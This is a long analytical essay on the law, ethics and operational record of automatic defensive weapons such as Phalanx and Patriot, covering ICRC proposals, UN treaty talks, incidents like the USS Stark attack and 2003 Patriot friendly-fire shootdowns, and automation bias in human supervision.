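Lawyers disagree about when an automatic attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a judgment after that. On that view, the officer who switches Phalanx to automatic must decide in advance whether every shot it might take would be lawful, across the whole area it covers and for as long as the mode stays on.

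Judging whether a target is lawful is much easier when the target is a missile. The law lets an attacker strike an object that contributes to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying it offers a definite advantage. A civilian truck that carries soldiers to the front is a military target only during that use, so a judgment made when a weapon is activated may be wrong by the time it fires. An anti-ship missile is military by nature, so it will not become a civilian object in that interval.

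A person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers are also protected, and they may lie still, wave incoherently or move toward the enemy for help. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which automatic attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

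When the target is a missile, distinction therefore mostly means recognizing whether an object really is a missile. The crew still needs to know what else could set off the gun. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which other objects might trigger it. Aegis crews check this by running their rules on local traffic with the weapons disabled. On the ICRC's reasoning, a crew that skipped such checks in busy waters could break the law even if its gun happened to hit only missiles.

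### Debris, stray rounds and time

Recognizing the missile correctly doesn't settle the other two duties, precaution and proportionality, because the shot can still hurt civilians. A Phalanx shell that misses can fly 5.5 km. The mount turns through 300 degrees, so in a harbor its stray rounds could land anywhere within about 79 square kilometers. If the captain limits the gun to a 60-degree sector facing the open sea, the area falls to about 16 square kilometers. This precaution also makes proportionality easier to judge, since fewer ferries and houses are in range.

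Over a city, proportionality depends on where the incoming weapon would have landed. A rocket headed for an apartment block will probably do more damage than the debris from an interception. If the rocket is headed for an empty field, intercepting it prevents almost no damage, and the debris may fall on a road. Iron Dome ignores such rockets, which saves interceptors and is also the better choice under the law.

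Precautions include verifying the target, choosing a weapon that puts civilians at less risk and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Attackers only have to do what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. But the ICRC argues that using an automatic weapon doesn't by itself excuse skipping a precaution. If a slower method would let a person step in and spare civilians, the law may require that method.

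The shortage of time therefore matters legally, as well as being a condition of US policy. When a missile is five seconds from impact, a crew can't check anything. If the same crew has a minute and an airliner may be nearby, it could be legally obliged to use a manual setting. On the empty ocean, with no civilians to protect, these rules give the crew little reason to use one.

The ICRC slightly overstates the control users have over existing systems. It writes that human-supervised ship guns and tank protection systems let the user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, but a tank crew has no time to stop an individual shot.

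The three duties also do very little to protect friendly pilots. They cover civilians, along with enemy fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight. Shooting down a jet from one's own navy is not usually a breach of these rules, so preventing friendly fire depends largely on the military's own interest in avoiding it.

### The moral objection

Some critics of autonomous weapons would object even to a machine that never hit the wrong target. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that nobody should lose their life without a considered human decision about that life. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not hold power over life and death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that killing by machine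 fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

The ICRC shares much of this concern. One of its experts said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned in August 2026 that the world was close to crossing the "moral red line" of machines targeting humans (The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

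None of this applies to a missile with nobody near it. The gun's software does not decide whether to kill anyone, and the missile might kill the crew if they took time to deliberate.

The critics' arguments leave room for automatic fire at munitions. Asaro's principle concerns the taking of human lives, so destroying a missile with no one aboard doesn't violate it. Heyns objected that machines remove a moment of deliberation where one may be feasible, and it isn't feasible with five seconds left. Sparrow thought the case for automatic targeting in restricted settings was stronger than other critics had admitted, although he still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons. These concessions cover particular uses and don't justify every weapon that a military calls defensive. A sentry gun that shoots people who approach a fence is also defensive, and it is the kind of weapon the critics oppose.

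The objection has a weakness even where people are the targets, because an artillery crew that shells a set of coordinates doesn't consider the individuals there either. Sparrow acknowledges that the strongest version of his argument depends on treating the robot as the one that kills. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, what respect requires is partly a matter of convention. I find the objection more persuasive as a reason for societies to adopt a convention against automatic killing than as proof that such killing is wrong in itself.

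### When there are people inside the target

An automatic defense may fire at several kinds of object, and most of them are harder cases than a missile:

| Object approaching the defended site | Military by nature? | Who is on board | What its motion can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | Yes | Nobody | Very little |
| Fighter jet | Yes | One or two aircrew | Whether it is hostile, friendly, damaged or defecting |
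| Airliner | No | Often hundreds of people | Whether it is off course or a threat |
| Shop-bought drone | No, only through its use | Nobody | Who is flying it and why |
| Speedboat | Depends on the boat | Its crew | Whether they are attackers or fishermen |
| Armored troop carrier | Yes | A squad of soldiers | Whether they are wounded or surrendering |

The ICRC names fighter jets as an example of objects that are military by nature. Its rules, like the Pentagon's "materiel" wording, would therefore allow automatic fire at a jet even though the shot will probably kill the pilot. When an enemy pilot dives at a ship, the attack is already under way, as it is with a missile. But a gun that selects targets only by course and speed would also fire at a pilot who had radioed an offer to surrender. This should be rare, because a pilot who wants to surrender has good reason not to fly fast and low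 at a warship.

How sure a crew should be that an object is a missile depends on how many people it might be carrying if it isn't. Suppose that a missile would kill 30 sailors if it hit, and that the gun destroys whatever it fires at. If the object might instead be a friendly jet with two people in it, firing kills fewer people on average than holding fire as long as the chance of a missile is above about 6% (2 / 32). If it might be an airliner with 200 people, the chance has to be above 87% (200 / 230). Phalanx applies the same tests in both cases, so the crew can allow for the difference only by keeping automatic mode off when airliners are around. The law is also stricter than this arithmetic, because the protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian.

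Shooting down a drone over a city can be unlawful or endanger people below, even though nobody is on board. A purpose-built attack drone is as military as a missile. But a shop-bought quadcopter is a civilian object until someone uses it for war, and a journalist's may fly just like a soldier's. Correctly recognizing a quadcopter therefore doesn't establish that it is a lawful target. A disabled drone also keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, one that loses power at a height of 1,000 meters while flying at 50 meters per second falls for about 14 seconds and lands about 700 meters farther on, possibly with its warhead intact.

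A vehicle's motion does not reliably show whether it is attacking. A base could set a gun to fire at anything that drives toward the gate at more than 15 meters per second, or 54 km per hour. The gun might stop a truck bomb, but it would also fire at an ambulance or a frightened family driving that fast. The ICRC similarly warns about weapons that attack utility trucks used by soldiers, because fleeing civilians drive the same kinds of trucks.

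Under the ICRC's proposals, an automatic weapon could destroy a troop carrier with ten soldiers inside but could not target one soldier on foot. This distinction makes sense if the concern is reliable recognition, since sensors can identify an armored carrier more easily than a surrendering person, but much less sense if the concern is dignity, because the ten soldiers also die without anyone having considered their lives. Applied consistently, the dignity objection requires that nobody be inside the target, a standard that a missile meets and a crewed jet does not. Most rules require only that the target not be a person, which is true of both.

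### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC first set out its position in May 2021, when it called on governments to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict all others. The restrictions, as reprinted in ICRC (2022), include limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which a military may use the weapon, as well as requirements for human supervision. The ICRC explained in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons."

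Whether a weapon is treated as targeting people or objects depends on what triggers it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and on any weapon whose target profile, the description it matches against sensor data, otherwise represents people. This wording would ban a sentry gun that reacts to body heat, but Phalanx would remain legal even if it killed a pilot, because its target profile describes a course and a speed.

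The law on landmines provides a precedent. Most countries have banned mines designed to go off when a person comes near, but there is no such ban on mines designed for vehicles, although these can kill everyone on a bus. Governments can therefore agree on a distinction based on the intended target, and designers can follow it, but weapons outside the ban can still kill many people.

The ICRC states in *Autonomous weapons* that its limits are in line with current military practice. This is mostly right for ships on the open sea. But one limit would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That would rule out Trophy on a tank in a city street. It would also rule out an automatic mode for Iron Dome over a town, even though its purpose there is to protect the civilians below. A treaty with this limit would need an exception for systems that intercept munitions,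 or armies would have to switch off defenses that save lives.

### Excluded by definition, or allowed under conditions?

Governments have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Governments could exclude defensive systems such as ship guns from the definition of autonomous weapons, or include them and permit their use under conditions.

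*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, included defensive guns because it covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even one used only to destroy objects. Under the draft, states were also to restrict such weapons to "military objects" and a defined perimeter. But it left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, which could have exempted defensive guns.

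The definition had changed by the time the group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new version, which describes a system capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Phalanx still seems to fit because it can shoot down a crewed aircraft, even if its operators only ever use it against missiles. Tank protection systems are a less certain fit because they target rockets, and anyone they kill is a bystander. A government that wanted to keep these systems out of a treaty could argue that engaging a rocket doesn't in itself result in loss of life.

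Israel, which operates both Iron Dome and Trophy, has favored a narrower definition. Israel's delegate welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to the text at the group's last session, according to a United Nations transcript. Many other delegations wanted a broad definition, arguing that covering a weapon doesn't mean banning it and that states could settle the prohibitions separately (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The ICRC agrees, and the Pentagon's directive treats Phalanx similarly.

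Setting conditions on ship guns seems better to me than excluding them from a treaty as a type. If a treaty excluded them, none of its limits would apply when a crew switched one on near an airport. A conditional rule can let the gun fire freely at missiles and still require the crew to keep civilian aircraft out of range.

Some of the conditions have been hard to keep in the text. The ICRC complained in its August working paper that the group's July draft had dropped the restriction to targets that are military by nature and contained no ban on targeting people. It proposed adding both. After the September session, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report didn't reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

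The convention's review conference in November 2026 didn't start those negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

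Magnus Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International and is critical of the result, describes the last night of bargaining. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the proposal said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" (Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and governments will decide only afterward whether it is binding.

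## What went wrong, and right, with automatic guns at sea?

Phalanx guns have failed at sea in two ways. In 1987, missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, whose gun didn't fire. The crew had left it in standby. In other incidents, guns fired and hit friendly ships and aircraft. Far more people died on the Stark than in the friendly-fire incidents.

### USS Stark

On the evening of May 17, 1987, the Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died.

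The most reliable account is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, in the copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act. Its approximate local times run as follows:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:15 | The captain, Glenn Brindel, visits the combat information center and tells the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on an Iraqi aircraft heading south |
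| 8:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
| 8:57 | Brindel goes to his cabin |
| 9:03 | With the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asks to send it the standard radio warning, and the tactical action officer says, "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | The aircraft turns toward the ship, and nobody in the room notices |
| 9:07 | The aircraft fires its first missile; a lookout reports a bright light, which the crew at first takes for something on the surface |
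| 9:08 | The aircraft fires its second missile while the crew sends radio warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 9:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report doesn't reach the tactical action officer; the first missile hits, and the second follows within 30 seconds |

Sharp found that the Phalanx was in standby during the entire attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual mode. Three days after the attack, Brindel said instead that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit (Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the crew put the gun in standby only at 9:08. Sharp's version deserves the most weight because his team cross-examined everyone involved. It might also explain a puzzle from the first days of the inquiry, when officials told the newspaper that the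 gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode (Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). In standby, with nobody at its console, it might not have alerted anyone.

Brindel said he normally kept the gun out of automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. That was a reasonable worry in the Gulf, where Iraqi planes flew over American warships every day. But it doesn't explain why the gun was on standby, because in manual mode the computer could have recommended firing without being able to fire.

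The better explanation is that the crew didn't expect an attack. Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, but none was an American warship. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1987) pointed out that Iraqi and Iranian planes had often locked their radars onto American ships and had always veered off when warned. Brindel also thought he had set a higher state of readiness than his watch believed was in effect. When an ensign went to prepare the weapons console at 9:07, the ship's second-in-command was in the chair and had to get up.

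Switching to automatic might not have been enough to save the ship. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow. The Stark's only Phalanx faced backward from near the stern, and the missiles approached along the very edge of the 60 degrees it couldn't cover. The crew would also have had to turn the ship, which stayed on the same course throughout. A badly connected wire also made the gun fail one of its tests from time to time. The crew was supposed to fire the gun monthly for calibration but hadn't done so in eight weeks, and some of them wrongly believed they could do it only in an approved gunnery area. The U.S. Naval Institute, however, found no evidence that the gun was out of order.

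The crew had more time than Brindel's account of a few seconds between sighting and impact suggests. The aircraft fired its first missile from 22.5 nautical miles away, and at roughly 600 miles per hour, the Exocet took about two and a half minutes to reach the ship. That was enough time to turn the ship and switch on the gun if somebody had recognized the launch.

Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach very differently. When an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, loaded a missile onto the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned toward the ship. None of these steps required an automatic mode or put the pilot in danger.

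Sharp reached a similar conclusion about the Stark. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his finding that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without it taking the first hit. He wrote that the captain had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the watch team's readiness for air attack "had disintegrated". Brindel and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, received reprimands and left the Navy without courts-martial.

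The Navy also revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf to clarify when a captain could act against hostile intent, according to a later article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The old rules had already given captains that authority and included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The revision therefore mainly addressed captains' hesitation. It may have encouraged them to fire too readily, since the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the Stark as part of the context when he reviewed the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 (U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*).

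### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun hit the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. The gun was in automatic mode when the Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four shells hit the ship. One went through a guest cabin, and the others bounced off. There were no casualties.

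The Jarrett was two to three miles away, well beyond the gun's effective range, so the shells had lost most of their energy by the time they arrived. This fits a burst aimed at something closer, with the battleship behind it.

Accounts disagree about whether a missile was nearby. The Pentagon places the burst during an Iraqi attack with Silkworm anti-ship missiles, one of which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. But The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate alarms that day, the second of which was false. The Silkworms came before dawn, and the Jarrett didn't fire because they were out of range. In the afternoon, the crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The Missouri launched chaff, which fell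 between the two American ships, and the Jarrett's gun fired at it.

The War Zone's account is more detailed, but it is a retelling from decades later. The Pentagon's account is official, but it comes from an investigation of uranium exposure and relies partly on a retired officer's memory. Even the Navy's descriptions of the morning attack differ. According to a U.S. Navy history, one Silkworm landed between the Missouri and the Jarrett, and the Gloucester intercepted the other on its way to the battleship. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* describes a missile passing close behind the Missouri before the Gloucester destroyed it. The Jarrett's logs could probably settle the timing.

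Chaff is also an odd target for Phalanx because it slows down almost at once and drifts with the wind, so it should fail the gun's minimum-speed test. That may be why the Pentagon called the burst a malfunction, though it gave no cause. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* is more cautious, saying the gun "allegedly" engaged the chaff. It also says shrapnel injured a sailor, which contradicts the Pentagon's report. A sailor could have fired the burst by accident, but there is no published evidence of that.

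If The War Zone is right, a mistaken warning led one crew to launch decoys, and another ship's gun, already in automatic, fired at them. Each crew's decision made sense for protecting its own ship. Neither account mentions any change in procedure afterward. An obvious precaution would be to stop the gun from firing toward a nearby friendly ship. Seen side-on from 4 km, the 270-meter Missouri spans about 4 degrees, and blocking a 10-degree sector around it would remove only about 3% of the gun's 300-degree arc. But the blocked sector would have to shift as both ships moved, and the gun could not fire at a missile coming from behind the battleship.

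### Two accidents in exercises

In October 1989, the crew of the cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the US East Coast. The gun hit the drone, but as the wreck fell, the system still classed it as a threat and fired again. Shells struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

The gun had fired at the right target both times, but the danger came from following it downward. If a drone is 1 km away at a height of 200 meters, shells that miss will pass roughly 400 meters above a ship 2 km away in the same direction. By the time the drone reaches the water, the barrel is nearly level and the same ship is in the line of fire. Phalanx keeps shooting at anything that still seems to be approaching because a damaged missile can still hit. It does not check what lies beyond the target, so the people running the exercise had to keep other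 ships out of the way.

On June 4, 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun west of Hawaii. The gun's radar either locked onto the plane instead of the target or followed the tow cable up to the plane. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still inside its engagement envelope.

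A human decision to fire didn't prevent the accident. The officer approved firing at the target, but the gun shot the aircraft. Phalanx can't recognize a friendly plane, so the crew could reliably protect the plane only by holding fire until it was out of range.

### USS Gravely

The clearest success came in January 2024, when the USS Gravely's Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile at close range. It was the first time a Phalanx had shot one down, and nobody reported damage or injuries.

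Early news reports didn't give the gun's setting. It may have fired automatically, or the crew may have tracked the missile and approved the shot before the missile came into range. Either way, the Gravely's crew had prepared their gun, unlike the Stark's crew. The missile still got within a mile of the Gravely, even though the ship's longer-range weapons are newer and better than the Stark's were.

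A missile stopped that close can still damage the ship. In a 1983 exercise, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim hit a target drone, but debris bounced off the water into the ship, starting a fire and killing a civilian instructor. The warhead of the first missile to hit the Stark never exploded, but Sharp's investigation found that this missile did more damage than the one that exploded, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. A gun that disables the warhead in the last few hundred meters may not stop the rest of the missile.

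### Comparing the two errors

| Case | Gun's setting | Human decision that mattered most | Result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Standby | Not preparing the gun or turning the ship | Two missiles hit | 37 |
| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Engaged the falling drone again by itself | Firing with another ship in the danger area | Shells hit Iwo Jima's bridge | 1 |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Automatic | Leaving automatic mode on with a friendly ship nearby | About four shells hit the Missouri | 0 |
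| Yuugiri, 1996 | Fired after an officer's order | Giving the order too early | A friendly aircraft crashed | 0 |
| Gravely, 2024 | Not reported | Having the gun ready | The gun destroyed the missile | 0 |

Keeping automatic mode on makes a missile less likely to get through, but makes the gun more likely to hit friendly forces. Suppose that a missile kills 37 people if it hits, that an automatic gun stops half of the missiles that reach it, and that a wrong shot kills an aircrew of two. Automatic mode then saves an average of 18.5 lives per attack, while each wrong shot kills two people. It saves lives overall unless wrong shots are more than about nine times as common as attacks. If the aircraft nearby are airliners with 200 people on board, attacks would have to be at least about 11 times as common as wrong shots for automatic mode to save lives overall.

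By this reasoning, Brindel could have been right to avoid automatic mode over a crowded Gulf in peacetime. His crew's mistake was failing to put the gun in manual mode, keep its operator at the console, turn the ship and warn the pilot earlier, none of which would have risked an innocent aircraft. The Stark incident is therefore weak evidence for leaving guns in automatic mode and much stronger evidence for keeping a crew ready to use them.

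### Why navies kept the automatic mode

Neither kind of error gave navies much reason to remove the automatic mode. The Stark's gun had not been in automatic mode, and investigators of the Yuugiri accident faulted the timing of an officer's order. Removing the mode would not have prevented either accident, but it would have left a crew helpless against a missile that nobody noticed until the last few seconds.

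Navies could also limit the danger to friendly aircraft without redesigning the gun, because a captain can leave the mode off.

Military institutions have an incentive to blame individuals, since reprimanding two officers is cheaper than changing the weapons on a whole fleet. The evidence against the crew is strong in the Stark's case but much weaker in the Jarrett's, where the Pentagon reported a malfunction without explaining it. On the El Paso, the software could not account for what was behind the drone, and this contributed directly to a death. That is a weakness in the design, though better procedures can reduce the danger.

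### Why the cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both errors and opportunities for error, and the public has neither. Navies don't publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode or how many harmless objects the guns track in that time. Even if the Jarrett's burst was the only wrong automatic engagement outside an exercise, the rate could be one in ten thousand hours or one in ten million.

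Even if we knew how many hours Phalanx guns had spent in automatic mode, we couldn't estimate the rate of wrong engagements precisely. When an event has happened once, the usual 95% range for the number to expect over the same period is 0.025 to 5.6. If all the guns together had spent 100,000 hours in automatic mode, the true rate could be anywhere from one wrong engagement per 4 million hours to one per 18,000.

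The count of errors is probably incomplete as well, because a burst that lands in empty sea may never become public the way a hit on a battleship does. In 1994, the Phalanx on the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired two rounds during a maintenance test at Pearl Harbor because sailors hadn't properly checked that the gun was empty. The accident was dangerous, but it isn't evidence of how well the gun recognizes targets.

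Failures to fire are even harder to count. According to The War Zone, the Missouri's crew switched all four Phalanx guns to automatic during the Silkworm attack, and none fired. If the missile never came within range, the guns worked correctly, but if it passed as close behind the ship as the Naval History and Heritage Command describes, they may have correctly calculated that it would miss or failed to recognize it.

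The Gravely's success is too little evidence to show how reliable the gun is. One interception in one attempt is statistically compatible with a gun that works only 5% of the time. The Stark adds nothing to that calculation because its gun never had the chance to fire. Navies may be able to make a better estimate from their own records, since newer Phalanx mounts store data from every engagement, though those data cover only the times the gun engaged something.

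## Can a human supervisor stop a wrong engagement?

US policy exempts some automatic defenses from senior review partly because a person watches them and can stop them. The best-documented test of that safeguard came in Iraq in 2003, when US Army batteries of Patriot, a long-range missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks, killing three people. Soldiers were at the controls both times and didn't prevent the shootdowns.

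Patriot defends an area, so its crews have more traffic to sort through than the crew of a ship's gun. They also tend to have more time, which should make supervision easier.

### Three incidents in Iraq

The Army had sent Patriot to stop Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In late March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and launched, killing both men on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes the British inquiry's finding that the crew had about a minute to decide. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision.

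A minute is several times as long as the Red Sea captains had, but this crew had little to check the software's classification against. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, so they matched more objects than necessary. The battery was operating alone, and the Tornado's IFF equipment may not have been working. The crew saw a track that met every criterion and didn't answer IFF queries. A more skeptical officer might have hesitated, but would have needed other evidence to know that the software was wrong.

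On March 25, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and attacked. Bode and Watts write that the attack destroyed the battery, while Fox News reported only that the pilot bombed a radar. The Patriot crew hadn't fired, so a supervisor could not have prevented the attack by stopping a launch.

By then the Army had added a safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) explains that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

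On April 2, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters only wanted to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

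The second look worked only if the officer knew which mode the batteries were in. An Aegis crew that uses its key-operated switch in a similar way knows that turning the key can release a missile. The Patriot officer either didn't know that "ready" would have the same effect or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. He doubts the launch crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft, since the system had classified it as a missile.

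Public accounts leave unclear how automatic the first shot was. Hawley links both accidents to the automatic mode, but in the British account a crew decides to launch at the Tornado. Bode and Watts describe the automatic mode inconsistently, both as requiring a person to make the final launch decision and as able to fire without one. If the lieutenant did approve the shot, the accident is evidence that having a person approve each shot can fail too.

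### A system that was nearly always right

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

The board's task force traced the friendly fire to three weaknesses. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships didn't reliably share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited defense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles and 41,000 coalition flights.

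These numbers help explain why crews trusted a system that was about to fire on their own side. If each of some 60 batteries could have tracked every flight, they had about 2.5 million opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, and two wrong shots would be fewer than one per million opportunities. The real number of opportunities was lower because no battery could see the whole country, but anyone watching the screen would still have repeatedly seen the software track friendly aircraft without marking them as threats.

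However, Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. A given engagement therefore had an 18% chance of being a mistake, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to stop a launch.

A supervisor who knew that figure still couldn't have helped by vetoing more shots at random, because that would have let through nine missiles for every two aircraft it saved. A supervisor who could catch half the mistakes but also stopped one proper interception in ten would have saved one aircraft and let through about one missile over the 11 engagements. A veto is useful only if the supervisor can tell good shots from bad ones much better than this.

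The task force recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair IFF and set up safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

### Why supervising is harder than operating

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

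The Army dropped its reluctance to use Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to manage each step. After the war, the Army was so confident in the automatic mode that it cut crew training and put less experienced soldiers at the controls.

Hawley thinks this was backward, because supervising an automated system often takes more skill than operating one by hand. An operator follows the situation from the start and gets constant practice, while a supervisor has little to do until something goes wrong and then has to work out what the software is doing and whether it is mistaken. That takes an operator's knowledge of air combat as well as an understanding of the software.

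Attention also fades when nothing happens for hours. After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." An operator whose attention has drifted must spend part of that minute working out what is happening, and if this takes 40 seconds, only 20 remain to judge the target.

Training could have helped, but crews mostly learned set drills. According to the British inquiry, they also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. People who have never seen the software make a mistake are unlikely to recognize one in under a minute. Hawley concludes that automation in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He adds that officials considered the requirement for human control met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

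Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had argued for it for years. But he first set it out in an unpublished 1992 paper, 11 years before the accidents. A senior specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the test script.

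He doesn't oppose automatic fire altogether. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that distrusts the software and checks too much could fail to stop them.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a problem the machine hasn't reported.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

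When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The subjects were students with no lives at stake, so the percentages can't be applied to a missile crew. More importantly, the students ignored correct information in front of them, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado may not have had any. Training people to be more skeptical could help when they have correct information, but a crew without it needs better sensors or a link to someone who knows where the friendly aircraft are.

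### When people choose the target

On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers fired about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar.

The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis displayed the climb correctly, but Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was descending, and the officer responsible for air defense didn't check.

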